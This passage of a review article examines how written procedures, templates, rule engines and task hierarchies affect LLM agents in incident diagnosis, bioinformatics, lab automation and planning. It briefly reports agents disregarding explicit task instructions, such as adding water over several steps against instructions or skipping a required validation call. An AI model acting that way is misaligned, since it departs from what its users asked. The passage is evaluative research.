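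The inventory case shows how an SOP can prevent a correct diagnosis. GPT-6 Luna described the problem only as a "microservice incident", which matched a general SOP that checks metrics, incoming requests and traces, but not logs. After the first round, the JudgeAgent wrongly named the cart as the root cause. When the same model could write its own queries, it found 1,291 log lines about refused connections to inventory, saw that inventory's traffic had stopped, and gave the right answer.

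The retest probably understates what good SOPs can do. Bi and colleagues wrote the 12 SOPs themselves, modelled on the examples in the original paper, and only four of them read logs. Without a fault type in the alert, GPT-6 Luna fell back on the same general SOP in 69 of the 90 cases. They also didn't run Flow-of-Action without its SOPs, so the lower score could come from other parts of the system. Still, the case shows that a badly matched procedure can make a capable model miss evidence it would otherwise have found. Bi and colleagues suggest offering procedures as optional guidance instead.

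Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, tested something close to this. Their system, OpsHarness, gives a general coding agent written knowledge that it can consult during a diagnosis. Averaged over four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results on two public benchmarks were:

| What the agent received | Correct first answers |
|---|---|
| Data only | 36.1% |
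| Three similar past investigations | 38.4% |
| General guidance and a profile of the system | 41.4% |
| The same, plus workflows, rules and tools drawn from earlier incidents | 59.0% |

General advice about diagnosis helped little, especially for GPT-5.5, which improved by less than two points. Knowledge of the particular system helped much more. In one case, an agent without this knowledge blamed a network-error counter that had jumped sharply, not knowing that it was always noisy under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor in another component, where the change was smaller but far more unusual.

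Copying past investigations into the prompt helped much less than exemplars did in the power-grid tests, and it lowered GPT-5.5's score from 51.2% to 45.3%. A plausible reason is that outages with the same symptom may have different causes, whereas grid studies of the same kind need nearly the same steps.

Some of the gain from earlier incidents may be harder to get in practice than on a benchmark. Bi and colleagues note that one of the two benchmarks, RCAEval, injects faults into only five services per system, so an agent could learn which services tend to be at fault. But accuracy also rose on nearly all of the other benchmark. A model rather than an expert wrote the workflows, using engineers' feedback on which diagnoses had been right.

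### Automating engineers' own guides

Microsoft's engineers already have SOPs for incidents, which they call troubleshooting guides. Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StepFly*, built a system that carries out these guides. One of their examples covers a drop in a service's availability:

1. Find the most common new error in the service's logs.
2. If it is a known error, stop.
3. Check whether a recent code change could have caused it. If so, recommend undoing the change.
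4. Compare the service's availability with that of a service it depends on. If the two are strongly correlated, pass the incident to the other team.
5. Otherwise, call an engineer.

The first step alone requires a 51-line database query with 11 values to fill in from the incident report. Models often rewrote such queries or left parts out. StepFly therefore prepares each guide in advance. A language model converts the query templates into small functions that take only the missing values, and builds a graph of the steps and the conditions for moving between them. An engineer reviews the results. During an incident, ordinary code follows the graph and assigns each step to an agent that can work only on that step.

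Mao and colleagues tested this on 80 past incidents with 15 guides. A run passed if the agent took the right path through the guide and reached the right conclusion. With GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, 94.4% of StepFly's runs passed, compared with 71.3% of ReAct's. Both had the same guides, so the difference measures the benefit of enforcing a procedure the agent already has. ReAct often stopped partway or wrote a faulty query. With the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, the pass rates were 84.4% and 61.3%, and the query functions accounted for about ten percentage points of StepFly's lead.

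The graph also lets independent steps run at the same time. In 72.7% of the incidents for the availability guide, the cause was the other service, and the check for it comes last in the written order. Running steps 2, 3 and 4 together finds the cause sooner. Across seven guides that allowed this, parallel execution cut the time by about half on average.

### Results from production

At Microsoft, more than 170 monitors now trigger a prototype of StepFly hundreds of times a week. Mao and colleagues report that it cut the median time to mitigate an incident by about 34%, but they don't describe the comparison behind this figure. The prototype mainly reads data, and engineers review its conclusions before changing anything.

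*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's system, which gives the agent more freedom. The engineers who own each service write skills for individual checks and workflows that connect them, and a lead agent adapts these as evidence comes in. The system found the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that Meta scored, and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. Incidents in which engineers used it took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation, but this comparison was observational, so those incidents may have differed in other ways.

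Reported speedups from the guides may also overstate how much they help, because teams write guides for familiar problems, which are probably quicker to fix anyway. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that Microsoft's engineers mitigated serious incidents 2.3 times as fast when the incident had a guide, and *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) cites a roughly threefold improvement at Google.

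*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a 17-week study of an assistant at Amazon Web Services, covering 232 production incidents. The assistant looked up the team's runbooks (another name for such guides) and posted its advice within about a minute. D'Antonio and Xie report that incidents took less and less time to resolve, but their weekly figures don't support this. Automatic alarms took an average of 4.2 days to resolve in the first phase of the study and 4.7 in the second, and customer requests rose from 7.8 days to about 9.6. The engineers liked the assistant, but the study had no control group, and resolution times depend on much besides diagnosis.

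### Faults that no procedure covers

The Amazon assistant was little help with new faults. In one incident, caused by a rogue internal library, it retrieved a loosely related runbook on "dependency issues". The engineer on call solved the problem by intuition, then wrote a runbook for next time.

Flow-of-Action can write a new SOP during a diagnosis. Pei and colleagues show one for input and output errors and describe it as imprecise but right in its general direction. Their ablations don't test this feature separately, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. No expert has checked a generated SOP, so the model is still planning from general knowledge, even though the plan is formatted as an SOP.

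Ghosh and colleagues argue that the tests used to diagnose one incident remain useful in the next, even when the cause is different. At Meta, for example, a sudden rise in rejected requests could come from a software change, a traffic test, a failing service upstream or an incompatible request, and the same checks can tell these causes apart each time. But someone still has to think of a new test for a fault outside the list. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosis agents, lists as an open question whether experience with one type of fault helps an agent diagnose a type it has never seen.

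An agent can at least recognise when its guide does not cover an incident. The availability guide ends by calling an engineer if none of its checks succeeds. Flow-of-Action's similarity threshold has a related purpose, but a very general SOP can pass the threshold for almost any incident, as the inventory case showed.

### Incomplete and outdated guides

Most existing guides aren't ready for an agent to follow. In a study by Mao and colleagues, researchers and engineers reviewed 92 guides line by line. Unclear instructions, such as a step that names no action or a condition that nobody can measure, made up 37.4% of the problems. Another 27.2% concerned database queries, often with values such as a time range written directly into them. An engineer would probably notice an old date and change it, but an agent that copied the query could get data from last year's incident with no error message.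 Experienced engineers revised all 15 guides before the StepFly test, so its 94.4% pass rate doesn't apply to unrevised guides.

Outdated guides are a problem for people too. Microsoft has more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides, and Unnikrishnan and colleagues found that missing information, broken links and incorrect instructions together accounted for over half of the complaints about them. They tried having a language model write new guides from records of past incidents. To keep the model from inventing commands, they required every command to match an engineer's comment character for character.

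Of the 26 engineers who rated the guides, 61.5% found them clear, but only 42.3% found them accurate and 23.1% complete. Thirteen answered whether they would adopt a guide with minor edits. The average was 0.23 on what appears to be a yes-or-no question, so probably three said yes. Copying commands exactly ensures that they are genuine, but it doesn't fill in steps that nobody wrote down.

A record of an incident can also contain the wrong diagnosis. Huang and colleagues describe an engineer who saw a sharp fall in database sessions and concluded that the database was at fault. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing it hadn't helped. The real cause was an overloaded processor elsewhere. A guide based on the first conclusion would have sent the next engineer to the database. The original engineer instead recorded that session counts are unreliable on their own, and solved a similar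 incident quickly six days later.

OpsHarness therefore tests each proposed change to its knowledge before accepting it. The change must improve accuracy or cost on the incidents it came from without making the other worse, and it must not worsen results on a separate set of incidents. Meta also replays past investigations and then requires approval from the owner of the procedure. D'Antonio and Xie relied on human review alone, which caught a suggestion to check a log file that didn't exist. But their system had no way to remove old advice, and in 17 weeks the documentation grew from about 61,000 words to 82,000.

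## Analysis templates and laboratory protocols in biology

Biologists write analysis templates, which describe how to turn raw data into a result, and laboratory protocols, which describe how to handle samples and instruments. If an analysis goes wrong, someone can usually rerun it on the same raw data, but a mistake in the laboratory can use up an irreplaceable sample or damage a machine.

### BioMaster's two stores

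A model that plans a bioinformatics analysis from general knowledge may choose the wrong steps, or choose the right ones and get the commands wrong. *BioMaster* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two stores of written knowledge, one for each kind of mistake. The planning agent searches the first for workflow templates, and the executing agents search the second for commands, parameters and fixes for common errors.

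*Knowledge Management with RAG*, part of BioMaster's documentation, gives example entries. One step of a template aligns sequencing reads, the short stretches of DNA or RNA that a sequencing machine produces, to a reference genome. The entry lists the inputs (cleaned reads and the genome), the output (a sorted file of aligned reads) and two tools, BWA-MEM and STAR. It doesn't explain how to run either tool or specify that BWA-MEM is for DNA and STAR for RNA. An entry in the other store gives the exact command for a single sorting script, with blanks for the file names.

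When a request arrives, the plan agent retrieves similar templates and writes a list of steps, each with a tool, inputs and outputs. The task agent looks up each tool and writes a script. If the script fails, the debug agent searches the same store for a remedy and rewrites the script. A check agent then confirms that the expected files exist, aren't empty and have the right format. If the user hasn't named a tool, the system uses the one in the template or, if there is none, searches the tool store. It relies on the model's general knowledge only if neither store has a suitable tool.

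### What the stores contributed

Su and colleagues tested BioMaster on 49 tasks with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. They compared it with AutoBA, an earlier agent for biological data, and with two simpler agents. The systems had different parts of the written knowledge.

| System | Written knowledge | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | 12 of 49 |
| AutoBA | Tool store | 13 of 49 |
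| Single agent | Both stores, merged | 24 of 49 |
| BioMaster | Both stores, separate | 47 of 49 |

The single agent with the merged store completed twice as many tasks as ChatGPT without a store. But when it needed a tool's parameters, its search often returned a general description of the workflow. Separate stores avoid this problem. BioMaster also had the debug and check agents, so the rise from 24 to 47 came from at least two improvements.

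In an ablation on four workflows, BioMaster completed every run of an analysis that compares gene activity between samples, but without its debug agent it never got as far as measuring the activity. The debug agent takes its remedies from the tool store, so some of this gain is also due to the written knowledge.

An evaluation of an earlier version of BioMaster tested the stores more directly. It used 20 tasks and included ablations of planning, tool retrieval and checking, according to the review *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026). A summary by CBIRT, a bioinformatics website, reports that longer workflows failed without the plan store, and that without the tool store the system did badly on specialist programs such as SmartPCA, which geneticists use to compare populations.

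The score of 47 out of 49 is generous in one respect, because a task counted as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. Under this rule, a system that succeeded in 47% of its runs on every task would still complete about 96% of the tasks. BioMaster is probably more reliable than that. In a separate test, it finished all 12 steps of a search for genetic variants in all five runs, but on a nine-step analysis of gene activity across a slice of tissue, it completed some of the later steps in only three of five.

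### Completed workflows and correct results

A workflow counted as complete if it suited the task, ran without errors and produced files that weren't empty, even if its numbers were wrong. In BioMaster's tests, one script looked for biological functions shared by a list of genes. It was written for numerical gene identifiers, but the previous step had produced a mixture of identifiers and gene names from mouse and human. The workflow completed all its steps even though the script couldn't match the genes properly. The check agent wouldn't catch this kind of silent failure by confirming that a file exists and has the right format.

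Su and colleagues compared BioMaster's results with those of manual workflows for four kinds of analysis and found close agreement. On maps of how DNA folds inside the nucleus, for example, the correlation was above 0.99 for every chromosome. Agreement was weaker when five students without bioinformatics training used the system. Their groupings of cells scored about 0.75 for agreement with an expert's (1 is a perfect match), and their lists of the most changed genes overlapped with the expert's by about 85%. Most of the differences came from settings such as filtering thresholds. A template can suggest defaults for these, but the best values depend on the data.

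The stores also didn't make up for a weak model. On 26 of the tasks, BioMaster completed 24 with GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but only 10 with the smaller Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B's success rate wasn't high, although Su and colleagues describe the rates as high with all five open models they tried. In one failed run, Qwen3-30B kept trying to install software from a repository that was private or didn't exist.

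In *BioAgents*, Mehandru, Hall and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between describing an analysis and running it. They let one copy of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, search nf-core's workflow documentation, and fine-tuned another copy on tool manuals. The system matched human experts at explaining the steps of three analyses. For the hardest, which assembles and compares coronavirus genomes, it couldn't write even the start of the code. Mehandru and colleagues blame gaps in the indexed workflows and too little variety in the training data, but the model's small size probably contributed.

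### SP-Mind's expert-written templates

Spatial proteomics measures dozens of proteins in each cell of a tissue sample and records the cell's position. The microscope takes many overlapping pictures, and software then has to correct the lighting, join the pictures, find the cells, measure the proteins and sort the cells into types. *SP-Mind* (Yuan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with tools for these stages and a set of templates written by experts in the field. Each template contains a strategy for the task, the steps that must come first, advice on parameters, and instructions for recovering from errors.

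The template for naming cell types starts from a table in which another program has already grouped the cells into clusters. Its main instructions are:

1. For each protein, rank the clusters from highest to lowest instead of relying on raw levels.
2. Look for combinations of proteins, including ones that should be absent, and never decide on a single protein.
3. Find the proteins that set each cluster apart from the others.
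4. Allow for missing markers, and label a cluster "Unknown" if the evidence is unclear.

The first instruction prevents mistakes that come from comparing the raw averages of different markers. Histone H3, a structural protein in the nucleus of nearly every cell, gives a strong signal everywhere. Suppose it averages 90 in one cluster and 95 in another, while a marker for natural killer cells averages 1 in the first and 6 in the second. Histone H3 has the highest raw average in both clusters, but this does not help identify their cell types. Ranking the clusters on each marker instead puts the second cluster first for the natural killer marker. AutoGen, a general-purpose agent without the template, used raw averages and labelled the clusters of natural killer cells and dendritic cells as T cells.

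SP-Mind chooses a template by looking for keywords in the request. For example, "quantif" loads the template for measuring proteins. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the search stops at the first match, so SP-Mind may load the template for only one stage of a request that covers several.

The experts revised the templates over four rounds, testing them on more than 150 real tasks. Yuan and colleagues then measured the templates' effect with 102 new requests. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and attempted each request three times. Biomni-SP is Biomni, a general biomedical agent, with SP-Mind's tools added.

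| Stages in the request | Requests | Biomni-SP | SP-Mind without templates | SP-Mind with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 88.3% | 95.0% | 95.8% |
| Two | 28 | 73.8% | 82.1% | 84.5% |
| Three | 21 | 36.5% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| Four or more | 13 | 23.1% | 28.2% | 33.3% |

The reported average success rate rose from 62.4% to 68.9% with the templates. This average weights each row equally, although the first row has three times as many requests as the last. If every request counts equally, the average rose from about 72.5% to 77.8%, or roughly five more successes per run through the benchmark. Nearly four of those were on three-stage requests. The gains on one-stage and two-stage requests were smaller than the variation between runs, and the gain on the longest requests was less than one request in 13.

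Single-stage requests left little room for improvement. On the longest requests, SP-Mind often made bookkeeping errors, such as saving a file in the wrong folder or passing an outdated path to the next tool. Advice on biological method does little to prevent such mistakes. The tools mattered far more than the templates, since adding the tools to Biomni raised its average from 19.3% to 55.4%.

A template can also make results worse. Yuan and colleagues had the agents name the cell types in four datasets, and scored from 0 to 1 how close the names were in meaning to the correct ones. The templates improved three of the scores, in one case from 0.534 to 0.630. On the fourth dataset, from pancreatic cancer, the score fell from 0.762 to 0.648, below the scores of both other agents that had SP-Mind's tools.

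Yuan and colleagues suggest that the templates suit some imaging techniques better than others. Ranking could be part of the problem, because some cluster always comes first for each protein, even if the sample contains no cells of the matching type. The template includes a note that a cluster in first place may represent a cell type despite a low level of the protein, which encourages treating the top cluster as a match.

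### From an unsafe centrifuge speed to a corrected plan

In the laboratory, an agent's instructions may go straight to a robot. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns a request for an experiment into machine code for pipetting robots, centrifuges and other automated instruments. Two pieces of ordinary code control the model. A state machine determines what kind of work comes next, and a rule engine checks every instruction against the limits of the instrument that would carry it out.

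The state machine tracks whether the system has background knowledge, a draft protocol and machine code. It also tracks whether the draft has passed a scientific review by a language model, and whether the code has passed the rule engine. After each action it goes down a list and follows the first rule that applies:

1. If the code has failed the rule engine, repair the code.
2. If the draft has failed the scientific review, revise the draft.
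3. If there is knowledge but no draft, write a draft.
4. If the draft has passed, write the machine code.
5. If the draft is waiting for review, review it.
6. If the code has passed, finish.

Read literally, rule 4 would send a finished plan back for more coding before rule 6 could end the run, so the working system presumably skips rule 4 once the code exists. Each state's prompt lists the tools the model may use in that state.

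The rule engine's verdict on a plan P is a product:

V(P) = ∏ ∏ check(o, c), over every operation o in P and every constraint c on its instrument

Here check(o, c) is 1 if the operation obeys the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so one violation stops the plan. The constraints come from a registry of 22 instruments. Some are simple ranges, and others depend on the state of the experiment, such as the rule that an incubator must not shake an unsealed plate.

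In one test, a plan called for spinning samples for 15 minutes at 25,000 g, or 25,000 times the force of gravity. The registry limits the centrifuge to 15,000 g, so the check returned 0 and triggered the first rule on the list, which takes priority over all other work. The system refused to run the plan and sent the model an error message with the requested speed and the limit. The model changed the speed to 15,000 g, and the rule engine accepted the new instruction.

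The new plan is safe for the centrifuge but may not be right for the experiment, because how completely a sample separates depends on both force and time. In the same rotor, 15 minutes at 25,000 g is roughly equivalent to 25 minutes at 15,000 g. The corrected instruction still sets the time at 15 minutes, so some material might stay in suspension. The scientific review may not catch this, because it takes place at the draft stage, before the machine code exists.

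Another of the published corrections has a similar weakness. A plan drew liquid from "new_plate", which wasn't in the registry, and the model changed the name to "plate_1", which was. The rule engine can confirm that plate_1 exists, but not that it holds the right liquid. A third correction did fix the experiment, by swapping two steps in a plan that sealed a plate before adding a reagent to it.

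### BioProAgent's benchmark and ablation

Liu and colleagues tested BioProAgent in simulation on 160 protocols to draft, 41 experiments to convert into machine code, 9 long protocols with 547 steps in total, and 30 plans with deliberate errors. The baselines were ReAct, Reflexion and the early general-purpose agent AutoGPT. All three had the same tools, including the rule engine, and a written SOP with instructions to validate their code and repair it until it passed. The experiment therefore compares a procedure that code enforces with one that the agent only reads.

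The table shows results with Gemini 3 Flash. The middle columns cover the 41 experiments.

| System | Hardware compliance | Parameter accuracy | Deliberate errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.996 | 0.287 | – |
| ReAct | 0.210 | 0.103 | 0% |
| Reflexion | 0.534 | 0.403 | 0% |
| AutoGPT | 0.911 | 0.468 | 0% |
| BioProAgent | 0.956 | 0.610 | 90% |

The compliance score starts at 1 and loses 0.2 for each dangerous violation and 0.05 for each warning. BioProAgent's 0.956 is an average of these scores, so it doesn't mean that 95.6% of the plans were safe. The single prompt scored highest because it produced simple code with few operations that could break a rule. Its low parameter accuracy shows that this code was often not what the experiment needed.

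ReAct often failed to call the rule engine, despite the SOP. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a version that couldn't finish until its code passed. This version still corrected none of the errors and got stuck in a loop every time. They attribute this to the length of the machine code, which filled the model's prompt each time the code came back for repair. BioProAgent stores the code elsewhere and puts a short label and preview in the prompt.

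The ablation removed one component at a time. All the scores run from 0 to 1.

| Version | Drafting | Compliance, 41 experiments | Code quality, long protocols | Compliance, deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.591 | 0.956 | 0.668 | 0.925 |
| No state machine | 0.262 | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.782 |
| No checks | 0.563 | 0.902 | 0.648 | 0.782 |
| No retrieved knowledge | 0.561 | 0.889 | 0.657 | – |

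The faulty plans scored 0.782 before any repair, so without either the state machine or the checks, the system did not improve them. On ordinary experiments, the checks added only about 0.05. Without the state machine, BioProAgent did worse than ReAct, which has none. The rest of BioProAgent evidently can't work without its state machine, but this doesn't show how much one would help a different agent. Retrieving published protocols and papers improved the drafts by just 0.03.

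The success rates reported for long protocols probably count runs that finished, so they need careful interpretation. BioProAgent's rate is 100%, which Liu and colleagues describe as 547 correct decisions in a row, but its parameter accuracy on these protocols was 0.718. ReAct's rate on the same protocols is 88.9%, even though its average compliance was 0.217 and a successful plan is supposed to have no violations.

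### AutoLabs and the case for better reasoning

*AutoLabs* (2025), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, seems to point in another direction. It describes a system that turns a chemist's request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that measures out liquids and powders. The researchers tried 20 configurations on five chemistry experiments, ten times each. The configurations used GPT-4o, o3-mini (which reasons at length before it answers), or both. The choice of model mattered more than anything else they varied. Reasoning cut errors in the amounts of chemicals by over 85% in complex tasks, according to the paper's summary. Across the four harder experiments, the average reduction was 75% with a single agent and 83% with a team of agents.

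In one experiment, for example, GPT-4o treated a 1% stock solution of ethylene carbonate as if it were pure. The chemist wanted 500 microlitres of each solution, with between 0% and 1% ethylene carbonate. A 0.2% solution needs 1 microlitre of the pure chemical, or 100 microlitres of the stock. GPT-4o would have had the robot add only 1 microlitre of the stock, making the solution a hundred times too weak.

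Reasoning improved the choice of steps much less. The researchers scored this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra steps. With a single agent, the average rose from 0.785 to 0.814. Teams in which one agent used o3-mini averaged 0.86, while those that used it for every agent averaged 0.80. The latter often added water over several steps, against explicit instructions. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark of long bioinformatics tasks, likewise found that agents tend to follow their own habits rather than a task's instructions.

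### Two kinds of error

Every configuration's prompt contained the robot's vial sizes and permitted steps, along with good practice such as adding solids before liquids. Ordinary code also wrote the final file for the robot. The 85% is the gain from a better model with the same expert knowledge. Because the experiment never removed the written procedures, the finding about reasoning doesn't show that they matter less.

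The errors also differed in kind. An agent that reasons well enough can work out the right amount of stock solution from the request, but not that a particular centrifuge has a limit of 15,000 g. Conversely, BioProAgent's rule engine would miss the dilution error, because its registry allows transfers from 0.5 to 1,000 microlitres, a range that includes both the wrong volume and the right one.

Other results in *AutoLabs* fit this division. The researchers tested two ways for the system to review its own work. A series of specific checks, such as those on units, waiting times and plates, mostly improved the steps. An open-ended review by a reasoning model mostly improved the amounts, cutting the errors by 37% in one configuration and by more than half in the others. Some steps were missing because the prompts left out the robot's ranges for shaking speed and temperature. Adding the procedures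 from three similar past experiments raised the F1 score for such steps from 0.49 to 0.63 in the hardest experiment but changed it little in the others.

Liu and colleagues also gave BioProAgent's tests to two reasoning models with a single prompt and no state machine. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think corrected 93.3% of the deliberate errors and Gemini 3 Pro corrected 73.3%, compared with 90.0% for BioProAgent with the lighter Gemini 3 Flash. The baseline agents' score of 0% makes the state machine look more necessary than it is, because a good reasoning model can fix most violations in a short plan.

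Long protocols were harder for the reasoning models, whose parameter accuracy was 0.41 and 0.44, compared with BioProAgent's 0.718. They did even worse inside BioProAgent, where their long chains of reasoning filled the context window and they succeeded on only about half of the protocols. All these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which should make fewer arithmetic mistakes and may handle long protocols better. A laboratory would still want the rule engine, because it takes little compute and a model that fixes 93% of dangerous instructions leaves 7% for the robot to carry out.

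### Who judged the results

The developers of these systems did most of the judging themselves or had software do it. SP-Mind had the most thorough human review. Three bioinformatics experts screened 134 test requests drafted by Gemini 3 Pro and rejected 32. They also checked whether the agents' output files were biologically valid. Yuan and colleagues don't describe the experts as independent of the project.

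For BioMaster, a bioinformatician confirmed that each workflow suited its task, and five language models rated the plans and scripts on 12 tasks. In *BioAgents*, the only expert who compared the system with other specialists was a member of the team. BioProAgent's scores came from its own rule engine and from Gemini 3 Flash, which also ran the system. Two other models' ratings of the drafts agreed closely with Gemini's.

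The AutoLabs team wrote the correct procedures for its five experiments, and one of the authors, a systems engineer, gave the expert assessment. The engineer was impressed by how the system handled complicated layouts, but had to correct several mistakes and overlooked others. In one experiment, neither the system nor the engineer noticed that the stirring commands were missing. The engineer concluded that a reliable system would need the standard operating procedures for each instrument.

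None of these evaluations had a robot carry out the agent's plan and a scientist measure the result. The review of agentic bioinformatics treats laboratory tests of an agent's proposals as a separate kind of evidence and doesn't report any for BioMaster.

### The cost of writing and maintaining the stores

Su and colleagues report that adding a tool to BioMaster usually takes less than 10 minutes if its documentation is complete and about 30 minutes if the set-up is complicated. No tool took more than an hour. At 10 to 30 minutes each, the 102 tools in their tests would take between 17 and 51 hours. This estimate excludes the time someone has to spend compiling workflow templates from published papers or existing pipelines.

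BioMaster can also draft an entry from a web page or PDF that the user supplies, using a language model to extract and summarise the relevant parts. This is faster, but if no expert reads the entry, a mistake in it could affect every analysis that uses the tool.

Templates that contain judgement take longer to get right than lists of commands. SP-Mind's templates needed four rounds of revision, and the fall in the pancreatic cancer score suggests they need at least one more. BioProAgent depends on a complete registry, because its rule engine can't enforce a limit that nobody has entered. Liu and colleagues say people must register custom instruments by hand, but hope a model will eventually read the limits from the manuals.

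The stores need upkeep as tools change. Su and colleagues write that BioMaster detects edited entries and updates its search index automatically, but the software's documentation instructs users to delete the index after any change so that the system rebuilds it. If the documentation is right, the agent may still retrieve an old command when a user corrects it but forgets to delete the index. Recording an entry's source and the date someone retrieved it makes outdated entries easier to find.

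SP-Mind can't yet turn a successful analysis into a new template, so experts have to write one for each new method. In *Process-Reward Tactic Evolution for Long-Horizon Bioinformatics Workflows*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this work by having an agent practise on Galaxy and distil its own procedures from the runs.

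## Expert-written task hierarchies compared with model-written ones

Troubleshooting guides and analysis templates contain both facts about their field and a way of dividing up the work, so it is hard to tell how much the division alone helps. This is easier to measure with puzzles, because the prompt can state every rule. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, have used hierarchical task networks (HTNs) to divide up tasks since the 1970s.

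### Tasks, methods and primitive actions

In an HTN, a task is something the system needs to do. A method is one way of breaking a task into an ordered list of subtasks, often with a condition for when it applies. A primitive action is a step the system can execute directly. The planner keeps replacing tasks with subtasks until only primitive actions remain. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) contrasts this with planning from first principles, in which a program searches for any path from the starting state to the goal.

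For example, suppose a red block sits on a blue one, which sits on a green one on the table. The goal is a tower with blue at the bottom, red in the middle and green on top. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on it. Five methods are enough:

- *rebuild*: do *clear*, then *build*.
- *clear*, if any block is on another: take the top block off a stack, put it on the table, then do *clear* again.
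- *clear*, if every block is on the table: do nothing.
- *build*, if the tower is unfinished: pick up the next block, stack it in its place, then do *build* again.
- *build*, if the tower is finished: do nothing.

The task *rebuild* then expands as follows:

1. *clear*: unstack red from blue, put red down.
2. *clear*: unstack blue from green, put blue down.
3. *clear*: nothing left to do.
4. *build*: pick up red, stack it on blue.
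5. *build*: pick up green, stack it on red.
6. *build*: nothing left to do.

The plan has eight primitive actions, and the planner produced it without searching or backtracking. However, these methods make some plans longer than necessary. If the goal were only to move the red block to the table and leave blue on green, they would use six actions when two would be enough.

### What hand-written knowledge was worth in 2002

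At an international planning competition in 2002, three of the 14 planners used knowledge that their developers had written by hand for each type of problem. *SHOP2* (2011) reports that one of them, an HTN planner, solved 899 of 904 problems. Another, TLPlan, solved 894.

The fully automated planners had only 508 problems available, so the totals aren't comparable. Speed is a better measure. All three hand-tailored planners were generally much faster than most of the automated ones, probably because they rarely had to backtrack.

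Long and Fox (2011), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, report that the organisers also wanted to measure how much work it took to write the knowledge but found no useful way to do so. The teams had to analyse each new type of problem, guess at rules and test them in intense sessions over two months. Later users applied the same family of HTN planners to drone operations, cyber security and synthetic biology experiments.

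### How a hierarchy drives a language model

In *ProcLLM*, the system described in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2026), a language model does the work at the bottom of the hierarchy. Ordinary code keeps a stack of tasks and shows the model only the top one. The model can read, overwrite or add to a file, or request verification. A second language model call then checks the task's intended effect against the files that should show it. If the task passes, the code removes it from the stack and moves on. Otherwise, the first model gets feedback and tries again. A run ends after at most 100 steps.

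The longer version of the paper, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), prints the hierarchies in full. The one for travel planning gives the model these tasks in order:

1. Take notes on the problem description.
2. Take notes on the origin, destination, dates and preferences.
3. Understand the flight search tool.
4. Choose a departing flight.
5. Choose a returning flight.
6. Understand the accommodation tool.
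7. Choose accommodation.
8. Write the answer in the required format.

In one run, the request was for a trip from Detroit to San Diego. By the fourth task, the agent's notes held the dates, the $3,000 budget and the inputs the flight tool requires. The agent wrote a short program that searched for flights on March 5 and found one for $720. It then had to copy the flight number and price into its notes before asking for verification.

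These hierarchies are looser than those in classical planning. Their methods have no conditions, and the lowest-level tasks are English instructions instead of executable actions. A classical planner can guarantee that its plan obeys its rules, whereas here a language model carries out each task and another model call decides whether it succeeded.

Hsiao and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple inequality. Dividing a task into *n* subtasks helps if

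P(whole task) < P(κ₁) × P(κ₂) × … × P(κₙ)

where P(κⱼ) is the chance of completing subtask *j*. This assumes that each subtask's chance depends only on the earlier ones having succeeded. Four subtasks with a 90% chance each give about 66% overall, so the division pays off only if the model would otherwise succeed less often than that.

### Results with and without a hierarchy

The researchers compared agents with no hierarchy, a hand-coded one, and one written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 43 travel requests, they tested the first two conditions and counted how many runs were still correct after each booking:

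| Model and hierarchy | First flight | Both flights | Flights and hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70B, none | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 70B, hand-coded | 53.5% | 41.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-oss-120B, hand-coded | 81.4% | 60.5% | 39.5% |

Even with the hierarchy, GPT-oss-120B got the first booking right only 81% of the time. When the earlier bookings were right, it got the second right 74% of the time and the third 65%, so it got all three right only 39.5% of the time.

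On block puzzles with three to nine blocks, GPT-oss-120B's success rate stayed at 70% with the hand-coded hierarchy, compared with less than 5% without one. The hand-coded hierarchy also helped at every level of difficulty in a game about surrounding a location with groups of soldiers.

Two smaller models with a hierarchy beat a larger model without one. GPT-oss-20B with the hand-coded hierarchy clearly outperformed the unaided GPT-oss-120B on the block puzzles, and also did better on a version of the soldier game with ten units in each group. Nemotron 70B with a hierarchy scored 80% at choosing recipes, compared with 0% for the unaided GPT-oss-120B. But Nemotron scored 50% without a hierarchy, so much of this lead comes from the difference between the models.

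### Planning knowledge or a reminder to take notes

The unaided agents scored so low partly because of how the system handles memory. The system gives the model its notes, its last response, its last ten commands and the output of only the latest command. If the model reads the request and then the problem description without taking notes, the request is no longer in its input. GPT-oss-120B often alternated between the two files until it ran out of steps, despite being prompted to take notes.

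Hsiao and colleagues found that they could reduce this difficulty on problems such as the block puzzles by making notes on both files part of the agent's goal. An agent with the usual full record of its earlier steps wouldn't have this difficulty at all.

The hierarchies contain little specialist knowledge. The recipe hierarchy only has the agent take notes on the request, the problem and the tools, with nothing about cooking or how to search for a dish. With this hierarchy, Nemotron's successes rose from 10 to 16 out of 20. The block hierarchy adds one piece of strategy, unstacking everything first. The experiment shows that a fixed sequence of small, verified tasks can help an agent that forgets what it has read. It doesn't separate this benefit from that of knowing a good strategy, which would require testing a hierarchy with only the note-taking tasks.

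### What the model wrote

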